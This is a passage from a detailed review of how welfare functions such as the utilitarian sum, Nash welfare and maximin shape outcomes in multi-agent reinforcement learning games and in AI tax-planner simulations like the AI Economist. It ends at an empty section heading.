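| Inequity-averse | Observed | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse | Estimated | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the agents' average returns over many episodes. Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to each return before taking the mean and subtract 1 afterwards. Without that adjustment, the benevolent group in the second row would score 0, because one of its members ate nothing.

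That group had split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. One would expect this from a preference that, like the utilitarian sum, doesn't depend on distribution.

The inequity-averse agents in the last row shared both the apples and the work. Each ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. Together, the inequity-averse agents ate about 12% fewer apples than the most productive group (1,353 ± 93 compared with 1,530 ± 289), but this difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap.

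Inequity-averse agents did worse when they could observe the others' actual rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that has just eaten looks better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. If running totals of reward keep 90% of their value at each step, an agent that eats one apple while the others have none is ahead by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the weight on being ahead is above 0.1, eating the apple lowers the agent's utility overall. Agents that observed rewards did stop eating under a strong penalty, so the researchers had to use a weak one.

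The agents in the last row also had a look-ahead, which credits each agent with the rewards it can expect from its current position, so a cleaner no longer appears so far behind. The two inequity-averse groups therefore differ in both the source of the rewards and the look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanation directly.

### How much equality costs

The 12% figure applies only to groups of five. The next table covers three group sizes in Clean Up and again compares benevolent agents that observe rewards with inequity-averse agents that estimate rewards and look ahead.

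| Agents | Benevolent: total | Benevolent: poorest | Inequity-averse: total | Inequity-averse: poorest | Fewer apples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,010 | 0 | 664 | 160 | 34% |
| 5 | 1,530 | 0 | 1,353 | 252 | 12% |
| 7 | 2,609 | 0 | 1,006 | 100 | 61% |

With seven agents, the inequity-averse group gave up well over half the apples. Its Nash welfare was 141, lower than the 198 of a benevolent group that estimated rewards, in which the poorest agent ate only 34 apples. When benevolent agents observed rewards, the poorest ate nothing in every case, so inequity aversion consistently helped the poorest agent, though the group's loss varied.

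The result also depends on what the agents can see. In the main experiments, each agent saw the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited the view to a window of 15 by 15 cells, the inequity-averse agents with a look-ahead ate nothing in Clean Up unless they had memory. Their reward estimates were still accurate, but the look-ahead gave wrong estimates of how well others were placed, so the agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist. Benevolent agents that estimated rewards still ate about 1,280 apples.

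In another variation, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. Giving those two more of the apples would increase the utilitarian sum, whereas equal returns would require giving them fewer. In every group, the two ate about as many apples as the others and ended up with about twice the return, even when the group could observe the difference in value. The inequity-averse agents came closest to dividing the apples equally, a third standard that differs from the one in their formula.

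### High scores without cooperation

Commons Harvest produced the strongest evidence against reading any single welfare score as a sign of cooperation. These are the results for seven agents.

| Agents' preference | Total return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| Benevolent, rewards observed | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, rewards estimated | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 |
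| Inequity-averse, rewards observed | −1,935 | 0.2 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, rewards estimated, chosen for total return | 271 | 15.2 | 0.3 |
| Inequity-averse, rewards estimated, chosen for Nash welfare | 209 | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| None, own reward rescaled | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 |

When benevolent agents observed rewards, their total return was more than three times that of selfish agents. But one agent collected about 560 of the 657 points, and the other six averaged about 16, compared with an average of 30 under selfish play. A designer who looked only at the total would call this a success, even though most of the agents would have done better under selfish play.

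Nash welfare is misleading in a different way. For inequity-averse agents that estimated rewards, choosing the settings by Nash welfare instead of total return cut the total from 271 to 209, about the same as under selfish play. Mohamed and colleagues call this a failure of the metric, because the agents became more equal by producing less. But the poorest agent's return rose from 0.3 to 27, so this isn't levelling down in the strict sense, and someone who gives priority to the worst-off could reasonably prefer the outcome under Nash welfare. The result doesn't show, however, that the agents had learned restraint.

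The last row is stronger evidence for that point. Its agents took no account of one another. The researchers only rescaled each agent's own reward, as a control, yet the group had the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum of any in the game.

The inequity-averse agents that observed rewards had a negative average total, which is possible only if they fired the beam. One extreme run probably produced this average. Its 95% interval is ±4,576, almost exactly what eight runs would give if seven ended near 0 and one ended near −15,500. If so, the agents stopped harvesting in most runs and attacked each other constantly in one. A return of −15,500 would take about 300 hits in an episode of 1,000 steps if every shot hit.

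### Sharing the lever in Escape Room

In Escape Room, several kinds of agent learned to reach the best total reward of 17, including benevolent agents that observed rewards and inequity-averse agents that estimated them. In each case, two agents escaped in every episode, while the other three pulled the lever and lost a point each time.

Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a running average of each agent's results over roughly the last 100 episodes. An agent that had been ahead of the others got less reward for further gains. The table compares the outcomes and also includes perfect turn-taking, which no group achieved.

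| Outcome | Total | Lowest average return | Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody pulls | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| The same three agents always pull | 17 | −1 | 6.96 |
| Inequity-averse agents with a ledger | 13.08 | 1.27 | 7.50 |
| Perfect turn-taking | 17 | 3.4 | 8.40 |

The ledger made the outcome much fairer but left the total about a quarter below the best. The utilitarian sum ranks fixed roles above the ledger, while Nash welfare and maximin rank the ledger first among the three outcomes that agents actually reached. Under maximin, a group in which nobody ever pulls also ranks higher than one with fixed roles, because its worst-off agent gets 0 rather than −1.

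Nash welfare gives fixed roles a respectable score only because of where its zero point is set. Mohamed and colleagues add 5 to every return, the amount an agent would lose by pulling the lever at all five steps for nothing, and then another 1 as before. If they had instead measured gains relative to what agents get without cooperation, the three agents at the lever would have had negative gains. A bargainer in that position would refuse the arrangement, and Nash welfare would not have applied.

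The lost quarter was due to poor coordination. Once every agent sometimes pulled the lever, the group needed exactly three to pull at each step. But each agent pulled at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled only 18% of the time. The door stayed shut if fewer pulled, and if more did, at least one agent gave up reward for nothing. Giving the agents better information about who had been ahead didn't help, because they still had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

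The researchers applied the ledger only after an agent was averaging more than 2 points per episode. When they applied it from the start, it penalised the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never developed.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which one agent moves first and usually does better as a result. A mediator, which is a separate learning system, chooses the leader at each step. The agents remain self-interested, but the mediator's objective is maximin applied to their expected returns.

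The simplest example is a couple who want to go out together but disagree about where. Each time they go out, the person who chooses the place gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If the same person chooses twice, they end up with 4 and 2 points. If they alternate, each gets 3, so the minimum score rises from 2 to 3 while the combined score stays at 6.

Simply taking turns as leader can fail in a game with a known end. The last leader has no future favour to earn and so no reason to be fair, which also removes the previous leader's reason. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's mediator tracks past rewards and can make future leadership depend on them. They report that it led to fairer returns than the methods they compared it with. Here the welfare function shapes behaviour without being part of any player's own reward.

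### Training on a formula and choosing by a formula

Mohamed and colleagues used Nash welfare only as a selection metric, a score for choosing among groups of agents that had already learned from some other objective. For five agents in Clean Up, they tried 108 combinations of preferences and settings. They scored each combination by its average over three runs minus one standard deviation, once using total return and once using Nash welfare, and retrained the highest-scoring ones.

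This comparison is weaker evidence about welfare functions than training agents on different ones would be. It shows which of the available groups had the highest Nash welfare, but agents trained directly on Nash welfare might have learned something that none of those groups did. The winning groups also differ in their social preferences, reward sources and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any of these.

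The choice of metric can still matter a great deal. Across all the social preferences in five-agent Clean Up, the group selected for total return had a social value orientation. In the new runs, it ate 1,405 apples and its poorest agent got 5. The group selected for Nash welfare was inequity-averse. It ate 1,353 apples, less than 4% below the other group's total, but its poorest agent got 252, about 50 times as many. Researchers who tune their systems for the highest total are therefore applying the utilitarian sum, whatever preferences they have given the agents.

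For a given type of agent, selecting by either metric usually led to the same settings, with differences for only 5 of 21 types in groups of five. The selection was noisy, though, and three trial runs were not always enough to predict how a retrained group would behave. When the researchers used Nash welfare to choose settings for the agents with a social value orientation, the retrained group ate 1,710 apples, more than any other five-agent group in the main Clean Up results, but its poorest agent ate nothing and its Nash welfare was 61.

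A cleaner experiment would hold the learning algorithm fixed and change only the reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2026) does this in two of its baselines, which use the same algorithm to train one set of agents on their own rewards and another on the group's average reward. Extending this design to Nash welfare, maximin and a rank-weighted sum, with enough repeated runs, would answer the question more directly than either of the two main studies does.

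### Language-model agents

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) found that language models lost the cooperative tendency they had learned from human writing when each was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on its own reward. The models became opportunistic and learned to exploit even advanced models.

Their remedy was Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that makes each agent account for how its behaviour influences other learners. It raised the players' combined payoff in three two-player dilemmas, one of which requires negotiation in ordinary language, and the agents still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. The researchers again measured success by the combined payoff, but no agent received it as a reward. A model trained on the combined payoff would have no built-in protection against exploitation, because its reward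 would not depend on how the payoff was divided.

Other researchers train a moral outlook into a single model. *MoralReason* (2025) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning to make decisions that follow utilitarian, deontological (duty-based) or virtue ethics. The test prompts didn't mention any moral framework. On scenarios unlike those in training, the utilitarian model scored 0.964 for agreement with utilitarian decisions, an improvement of 0.757. Training also worked for deontological ethics but was less successful for virtue ethics. These scores measure whether a model makes the decisions a moral theory recommends, not how the poorest member of a group of such models would fare in a game like Clean Up.

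*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses an explicit utility function but no reward. The researchers calculated the best choices in a prisoner's dilemma for agents with different preferences, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate those choices. Their moral agent follows the homo moralis theory, which in its standard form gives a weight of 1 − κ to the agent's own payoff and κ to the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way.

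In the earlier two-player game, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting is worth 5 − 3κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 + 3κ and defecting is worth 2. In both cases the agent cooperates if κ is above one third. The agent gives no weight to how the other player fares, so it can cooperate even though nobody has specified how to combine the players' interests.

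## The AI Economist: two objectives for a tax planner

In the experiments so far, designers got agents to cooperate mostly by changing what the agents wanted. A tax planner leaves the agents selfish and changes the payoffs of their choices. In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues trained such a planner on two different welfare functions in the same simulated economies, so their results are evidence of how much the choice of function matters. Two preprints, from 2020 and 2021, preceded the 2022 paper and differ from it in some details.

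### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

The simulated economy, called Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid on which four or ten agents collect wood and stone. An agent with one unit of each can build a house and earn between 10 and 30 coins for it, depending on the agent's fixed building skill. Agents can also sell each other wood and stone for up to 10 coins a unit. Trade only moves coins between agents, so the group's total income comes entirely from building houses.

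Everything an agent does costs labour. In the 2021 preprint, Zheng and colleagues list the costs: 0.21 units to move or gather, 0.05 to trade and 2.1 to build. An agent's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins it holds, L is all the labour it has done so far, and η controls how quickly extra coins lose their value. At the preprint's setting of η = 0.23, an agent's first 100 coins add about 45 units of utility and the next 100 add about 32.

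The agents learned to specialise without being assigned roles. Those with low building skill gathered and sold materials, while those with high skill bought materials and built. Without taxes, the most skilled agent worked hardest, earned most and ended up with the highest utility.

Zheng and colleagues used six versions of this economy. Two use Open-Quadrant, a map of four connected regions, one with four agents and the other with ten. The other four use Split-World, where water separates a half with wood and stone from a half with only stone. These four versions each have ten agents and differ in which agents start in the richer half.

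### How the planner taxes

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the same schedule applies to every agent. Each rate is a multiple of 5% from 0% to 100%, so there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules.

The bracket limits copy the US federal income tax for 2018, with one coin standing for $1,000. Under the federal rates, an agent that earned 100 coins in a year would owe 10% of the first 9.7 coins, 12% of the next 29.8, 22% of the next 44.7 and 24% of the last 15.8, for a total of 18.2 coins.

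At the end of the year, the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents. With four agents, each gets back a quarter of the tax it pays, so a 40% rate takes only 30% of an extra coin. With ten agents, the same rate takes 36%. This refund would be negligible in a country of millions, so high rates discourage work less in these small economies than they would in a large one.

The planner can observe market prices, the previous year's incomes, and each agent's coins and materials, but not the agents' skills. This restriction comes from the economist James Mirrlees's theory of income tax. If a government knew everyone's skill, it could charge skilled people a fixed sum regardless of how much they worked. Because it can observe only income, it has to tax income instead, which makes extra work less rewarding.

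### Training the planner and the agents together

The planner's reward at each step is the change in welfare from the previous step. Without discounting, these rewards would add up to the change in welfare over the whole episode. Zheng and colleagues discount by a factor of 0.998 per step, so the same rise in welfare counts about 13.5% as much at the last step as at the first. They calculate welfare from what the agents have in each episode and then average over episodes, so the planner maximises expected welfare, not the welfare of expected returns.

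Training is difficult because the agents' best behaviour depends on the tax schedule, the best schedule depends on how the agents behave, and both keep changing. The agents also start out unskilled, so many of their actions require labour and few earn coins. Under a heavy tax, they can learn to do nothing at all.

The remedy combines curriculum learning, which starts with easy problems and makes them harder, with entropy regularisation, which rewards a learner for keeping some randomness in its choices:

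1. For 50 million steps, the agents learn in an economy without taxes, while the cost of labour rises gradually to its full level.
2. Taxes begin. A cap on the rates starts at 10% and rises gradually to 100%.
3. A large bonus for randomness keeps the planner's rates close to random, so the agents learn to respond to many different schedules.
4. The bonus shrinks, and the planner begins to optimise at roughly 30 million steps.
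5. The planner and the agents continue to learn together. The phase with taxes lasts 1 billion steps.

The order matters. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because agents that had not yet learned to work well gave it misleading results. Even with the full procedure, the planner's reward fluctuated widely early in training.

### The objective called utilitarian

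In the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues listed three ways to weight a sum of utilities. Equal weights were "utilitarian", putting all the weight on the poorest agent was "Rawlsian", and a third option made each agent's weight proportional to one over its coins. The later versions apply the word "utilitarian" to any weighted sum of utilities, and the planner trains on the third option:

W = Σ ωᵢuᵢ, with ωᵢ = (1/Cᵢ) / Σ(1/Cⱼ)

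The name is misleading, because this objective gives far more priority to poorer agents than a plain sum would. As noted earlier, it would be the harmonic mean if utility were just coins. The table uses the simulation's own utility function and two agents who have done no labour, one with twice as many coins as the other. It shows how much an extra coin for the poorer agent counts, compared with an extra coin for the richer one.

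| Objective | Relative value of a coin to the poorer agent |
| --- | --- |
| Plain sum of the agents' utilities, η = 0.23 | 1.17 |
| Nash welfare of coins | 2 |
| Harmonic mean of coins | 4 |
| Inverse-income objective, η = 0.23 | 4.8 |

The inverse-income objective gave the planner a very strong incentive to redistribute between these two agents, while the plain sum would have given it little.

The inverse-income objective also has a flaw that the other three lack. It can fall when one agent gains and nobody loses. Its weights depend on the agents' current coins and always add up to 1. When the richer agent gains coins, its utility rises but its weight falls, so the poorer agent's lower utility counts for more. The next table gives the scores for two agents, again calculated from the formula without labour.

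| Coins held | Score with logarithmic utility | Score with η = 0.23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.432 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.21 | 0.577 |
| 1 and 100 | 0.05 | 0.433 |
| 1.1 and 100 | 0.14 | 0.574 |

With logarithmic utility, raising the richer agent from 3 coins to 100 cuts the score from 0.27 to 0.05. The simulation's utility function is closer to linear, so the same change barely changes the score, but raising the richer agent from 10 coins to 100 still lowers it from 0.577 to 0.433. In the last row, the score is slightly lower than in the second row even though both agents have more coins, so the objective can violate the Pareto principle.

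With two agents and η = 0.23, the score rises with the richer agent's coins until that agent has about 10.9 times as many as the other, and then it falls. With four agents, three of whom have equal amounts, the score starts to fall when the fourth has about 8.2 times as many coins as each of the others. These limits are higher when the richest agent works hardest, as it did in the economy without taxes, because its extra labour reduces the gap in utility.

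Beyond the turning point, a planner could increase its reward by making the richest agent earn less, even if nobody else gained. An oversized penalty for inequality has the same fault. This may seldom have affected the schedules here, since a planner can usually get more reward by moving the richest agent's coins to the others than by only reducing them. Still, the fault would be easy to avoid by applying alpha-fairness to coins, which gives a similar priority to the poor and never lowers the score when somebody gains.

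Two details of the formula are unclear. The main text of the 2022 paper describes the weights as based on pretax income, but the formula in its methods section uses the coins that agents hold, which include the effects of taxes and redistribution. Suppose two agents earn 10 and 2 coins, hold 8 and 4 after taxes and redistribution, and have utility equal to the coins they hold. The score is 3.33 before the tax. After it, the score is 4.67 with weights based on pretax income and 5.33 with weights based on coins held, so the second version rewards redistribution more in this example. The weights are also undefined at the start, when agents have no coins and the formula divides by zero. Any program that runs the formula needs a special rule for that case, and the rule could matter early in an episode.

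### Labour and equality times productivity

The second objective, equality times productivity, is a rank-weighted sum of coins, as derived earlier. For four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.

Equality times productivity ignores labour, so it would give equal scores to two tax schedules that left every agent with the same coins, even if the agents worked twice as hard under one of them. The inverse-income objective would prefer the schedule with less work. The agents have some protection from overwork under either objective, because each chooses its own labour and stops when another house is no longer worth the effort.

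The two objectives differ in what they measure, how they weight the agents, and whether agents' effort lowers the planner's reward. If planners trained on them behave differently, any of these differences could be the cause.

### The Saez formula

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with three other taxes. The "free market" has no tax at all, and "US Federal" uses the progressive rates of 2018, in which higher incomes face higher marginal rates. The most demanding comparison is with a formula from Emmanuel Saez's *Using elasticities to derive optimal income tax rates* (2001). The best marginal rate at income z, according to Saez, is

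τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e(z))

- G(z) is the average welfare weight of the people who earn more than z, on a scale where the average for everyone is 1. It is low when society cares less about an extra coin for the rich.
- a(z) compares how much income people earn around z with how many people earn more than that.
- e(z) is the elasticity of income, which measures how strongly people respond to tax. An elasticity of 1 means that if the share of each coin they keep falls by 1%, their income falls by 1%.

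The formula balances two effects. A higher rate at z collects more money from everyone above z, which is worth more when G is low. It also discourages people at z from earning, which loses more revenue when a and e are high. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, the best rate is about 26% with an elasticity of 0.87 and about 9% with an elasticity of 3.

Saez's analysis assumes that each person decides once how much to work and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's income. Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in an economy of this kind, with 100 agents who choose their hours once and never trade. This is a useful check because the right answer is known. The planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as Saez's formula gives, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant.

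In Gather-Trade-Build, the assumption fails because agents trade. With four agents on the Open-Quadrant map, the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins applies directly only to the most skilled agent. When that rate rises, the agent buys less wood and stone. Prices and the volume of trade fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although neither reaches that bracket. The standard elasticity leaves out this loss to the poorer agents.

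Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity in the usual way, with a regression on incomes under different flat taxes, and got 0.87. But when they tried a range of elasticities in the Saez formula, welfare was highest at about 3. They attribute much of the mismatch to interactions between agents.

For each economy and objective, Zheng and colleagues then gave the Saez tax whichever elasticity worked best in this search. The formula still had only one adjustable number, while the planner was a neural network that could adjust all seven rates every year. The formula also wasn't designed for either objective. It used welfare weights of one over income in both cases, and they acknowledge in the 2020 preprint that this doesn't exactly match even the inverse-income objective, because it treats utility as linear in coins. The comparison therefore shows that the planner beat a well-tuned version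 of a simple formula, but not how it would compare with the best schedule an economist could design for this economy.

### What the planner achieved

Zheng and colleagues repeated each Open-Quadrant experiment ten times and each Split-World experiment five times. After the first phase without taxes, the agents continued training under each tax separately. On the Open-Quadrant map, the planner's gains over the Saez tax were as follows.

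| Number of agents | Gain in the inverse-income objective | Gain in equality times productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The planner achieved the highest average welfare in all six economies under both objectives. Comparing it with three rival taxes in each case gives 36 comparisons, and its lead was statistically significant in 35. The exception was its lead over the US Federal tax in equality times productivity, in the Split-World economy where the two agents of middling skill start in the richer half. If there were no real differences, about two of the 36 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so chance can't explain 35 significant results.

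The percentages in the two columns aren't comparable, so we can't tell from the table whether the planner was better at one objective than at the other. Equality times productivity has a natural zero, an economy without coins, but the inverse-income objective is an average of utilities whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every agent's utility would change nobody's behaviour, but scores of 108 and 100 would become 118 and 110, and the gain would shrink from 8% to 7.3%.

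In the four-agent Open-Quadrant economy, the planner's schedule was neither progressive nor regressive. It set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Compared with the other taxes, it produced these changes:

- The most skilled agent transferred 46% more wealth to the others.
- The less skilled agents earned 9% more from trade.
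- Equality of income was at least 9% higher.
- Agents reported 92% fewer yearly incomes above 510 coins, and at least 64% more between 204 and 510.

Part of the gain in equality thus came from trade, before any redistribution. The volume of trade was highest under the planner's taxes, and it rose with tax revenue, average income and equality. These are correlations, but they fit the explanation for why the Saez formula fell short. A tax schedule that keeps the best builder buying materials raises the incomes of the agents that sell them.

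### The cost of equality in output

The economy without taxes always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. This trade-off arose because agents that kept less of what they earned chose to work less, not because anyone had written it into the simulation.

In the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues trained a planner to maximize equality times productivity. Compared with no tax, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, a gain of about 31% in the objective. Under this objective, an 11% fall in productivity is worth accepting if equality rises by more than about 12%. Someone who cared only about productivity would consider the planner's result a loss.

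Full redistribution made incomes almost perfectly equal, but productivity fell so far that the product of equality and productivity was much lower than under the other taxes. Using this product as the objective therefore prevented levelling down in this economy, at least in its extreme form.

### Gaming the tax

Some agents in the simulation learned to pay less tax by moving work between years so that their income was uneven. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays only 60. The agents could not conceal income, so this wasn't tax evasion.

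This form of gaming works only where a higher income can face a lower marginal rate. High-income agents used it under such schedules, including the planner's, but not under the progressive US Federal tax. Zheng and colleagues report that the planner's tax lost more revenue as gaming increased but still collected more than any other tax.

"The AI Economist" presents this as evidence that the planner copes well with strategic taxpayers. That seems fair, since the planner learned alongside agents that were gaming its taxes and still achieved the highest welfare. But the planner also created the opportunity for gaming, because it was free to set progressive rates. Its reward depended on the agents' coins and labour, so it didn't penalise gaming as such. A real government might object, because people who can choose when to earn would pay less tax than people with the same total income and a steady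 wage.

### How much the objective mattered

The ordering of the two conventional taxes gives the clearest evidence that the welfare function matters. On the inverse-income objective, the Saez tax always scored higher than US Federal. On equality times productivity, US Federal often scored higher, especially with ten agents. A government choosing between these two taxes could therefore get opposite advice from two formulas that both claim to balance output against equality. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the Saez tax used a separately tuned elasticity for each objective.)

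With four agents on the Open-Quadrant map, the planner learned similar tax schedules for the two objectives. With ten agents, however, the rates on incomes between 9 and 160 coins followed different patterns, and rates were lower overall under equality times productivity. A planner that counts extra output as a benefit but ignores the effort behind it would be expected to set lower rates. The difference in how the objectives weight the agents could also explain the lower rates.

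Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of schedules from 80 training runs. When two runs had the same economy and the same objective, the median distance was 0.15. When they differed in either respect, it was 0.57. If all seven rates differed by the same amount, these distances would mean gaps of about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket.

The small distance between repeated runs means that the planner's odd-looking schedules weren't accidents of training. The larger distance is weak evidence about the choice of objective, because it mixes changes of objective with changes of map. Based on the number of runs in each setting, 2,900 pairs differed in some respect, but only 300 of them had the same economy with different objectives. The other 2,600 had different economies, so the median over all 2,900 could be 0.57 even if changing the objective alone had little effect.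 Reporting the 300 pairs separately would have shown how large that effect was.

Zheng and colleagues also did not train a planner on the plain sum, Nash welfare or maximin. Both of their objectives give strong priority to poorer agents, so the similar schedules with four agents can't show that the choice of formula is unimportant. A more informative experiment would include the plain sum of the same utilities, under which a coin for one agent counts only 1.17 times as much as a coin for an agent with twice as many. A planner trained on that sum might set very low taxes, although it would still have to account for how the most skilled agent's purchases affect everyone else.

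### The 2020 version and the games with people

The 2020 preprint reported a 16% gain over the Saez tax in equality times productivity, compared with 12% in the 2022 paper. The preprint covered a single map with four agents. Its Saez tax was also weaker, because Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity by regression on recent incomes and tax rates instead of searching for the value that worked best. That may explain some of the difference between the two figures, but other things also changed, including the length of training and how the agents' starting places were assigned.

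The preprint also reports experiments that tested a tax schedule on people, which the 2022 paper leaves out. Groups of four US participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played a version of the game for five minutes at a time. Each person earned a fixed payment and a bonus proportional to their utility in the game, about $11 on average for half an hour. In each session they played under four different taxes, in random order.

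In the experiment with human participants, the researchers used one fixed tax schedule from their simulations instead of running the planner. They called it "Camelback" because of its two humps. They did no retraining, but divided the schedule's income brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated agents. The game was also simpler, with no trade and no labour cost except for building.

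| Measure | Games analysed | Result for the Camelback schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equality times productivity | 51 | Better than no tax, similar to Saez and US Federal |
| Inverse-income objective | 60 | Better than all three other taxes |

Salesforce, the software company that employed most of the researchers, called this performance "surprising and encouraging" in its summary of the work. This result is some evidence that a schedule can still work with people, who behaved quite differently from the simulated agents. For example, they often blocked one another's way to materials, which made productivity vary a great deal.

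The two results warrant caution, partly because they come from separate batches of games, one for each measure. The company's count of 125 games includes 14 that the researchers dropped because the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins. They meant to remove games with connection problems or idle players, but taxes can also affect how much people produce, so the rule might have removed some games in which the tax policy itself failed. In the first batch, they treated each participant as a separate data point, which can make a result look more certain than it is, because the four people in a game share the same equality and productivity. In the second batch they compared whole groups, which is sounder.

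The lack of trade in the experiment with people matters most for interpreting its results. In the simulation, the planner's advantage over the Saez tax depended partly on how taxes affected trade between builders and gatherers. The lack of such trade may be why the Camelback schedule did no better than the Saez tax on equality times productivity in the experiment, although differences between human and simulated behaviour could also explain it.

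### Do the simulated workers respond as real ones would?

Past data may not reliably predict the effects of a tax, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Robert Lucas made this objection famous in 1976. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids the problem by design, because the agents adapt to every tax schedule the planner tries.

That is true inside the simulation, but to apply the method to a real economy, a designer would still need to know what people want and how burdensome they find work. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the skills, the burden of labour and η so that incomes under the US Federal tax roughly matched American incomes in 2018. But different assumptions can produce the same spread of incomes under one tax and quite different responses to another. If real workers cared more about leisure than the simulated ones, the planner's schedule could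 discourage far more work than it did in the simulation.

The agents might also respond badly to the tax because they haven't finished learning. No theorem guarantees that each agent has found its best response, and if an agent hasn't found a way to avoid a high rate, that rate looks better than it is. The other taxes have the same problem, since the same kind of agents learned under them, but a changing schedule is presumably harder to learn than a fixed one. Researchers could check by freezing the finished planner and training new agents against it to see whether they find better responses than the original agents did.

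Zheng and colleagues agree that their conclusions don't apply to real economies, and they leave more realistic simulations to later research. They also concede that nobody can explain the planner's schedules intuitively. They see the variation from map to map as evidence that the planner adapts well to each economy, and the small distances between repeated runs support this view. But the variation between maps is a drawback for a government, which has one economy and knows its features only roughly. The government would also have to explain to someone earning $100,000 why their marginal rate is higher than that of someone earning three times as much.

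## Later tax planners and language models that allocate resources

The AI Economist and four later tax planners, from 2025 and 2026, all left open how a planner's taxes would differ under the plain sum, Nash welfare and maximin. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to set the rates. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Hierarachical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Zhao and Li, 2026) trained planners by reinforcement learning.

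| Planner | What it aims at | How the researchers judge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karten and colleagues | Sum of each worker's utility divided by pre-tax income | The same formula |
| Wang and colleagues | Whatever the model considers "best for society" | Equality times productivity, measured on wealth |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discounted sum of all agents' rewards (general method) | Equality times productivity |
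| Guo and colleagues | Discounted sum of log(output) × (1 − Gini) | Output, consumption, inequality and survival, separately |

The papers give little justification for these objectives. Karten and colleagues defend measuring welfare in utility, as optimal-tax theory does, instead of income, but they don't argue for dividing by income. Guo and colleagues do explain why they take a logarithm.

### A language model that proposes tax rates

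The planner in *LLM Economist* learns "in context", which means that its network never changes. It improves because the simulation keeps adding results to the text it reads. In the main experiments one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, plays the planner and all 100 workers:

1. Each worker gets a fixed skill, drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data, and a short biography.
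2. At each step, a worker reads its recent income, taxes and utility, and chooses between 0 and 100 hours of work a week. The prompt can include a hint, for example that cutting hours lowered utility last time.
3. After 128 steps, which make up a tax year, the planner reads summaries of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best schedule so far. It can then move the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points.
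4. The simulation shares out the revenue equally, and the workers adjust to the new rates.

The planner's prompt includes instructions to try varied tax rates and then settle on the best. With both instructions, the planner reached 84.9% of the highest welfare, compared with 77.9% without the first and 63.0% without the second. These instructions therefore had the kind of effect that a training setting has in other systems.

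Karten and colleagues tested two kinds of worker. "Isoelastic" workers have a utility function similar to that of the agents in the AI Economist. "Bounded" workers have the same function, minus a fixed penalty whenever they are dissatisfied with their taxes. The language model classifies each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied based on the worker's biography. For example, one simulated entrepreneur earning about $180,000 says he is satisfied because he keeps at least 65% of the next dollar he earns and pays less than 25% of his income in tax overall.

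With bounded workers and the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher than the 2024 US federal rates, and a "Saez" schedule scored 114% higher. The Saez schedule isn't an independent benchmark, because it was derived from the planner's own solution. The researchers couldn't estimate a single elasticity for seven brackets, so they tried schedules close to the planner's and kept the one with the highest welfare. This local search on the objective mainly shows that the planner hadn't found the best schedule near its own.

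The planner flattened the lowest four brackets and took about five points off the top rate, while the Saez schedule raised the rate on incomes between $192,000 and $244,000. With isoelastic workers, the planner's schedule resembled the Saez schedule but had lower rates throughout, and it again scored lower. It is hard to isolate the effect of the workers' utility because the isoelastic experiment also used three brackets instead of seven.

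### What the 93% consists of

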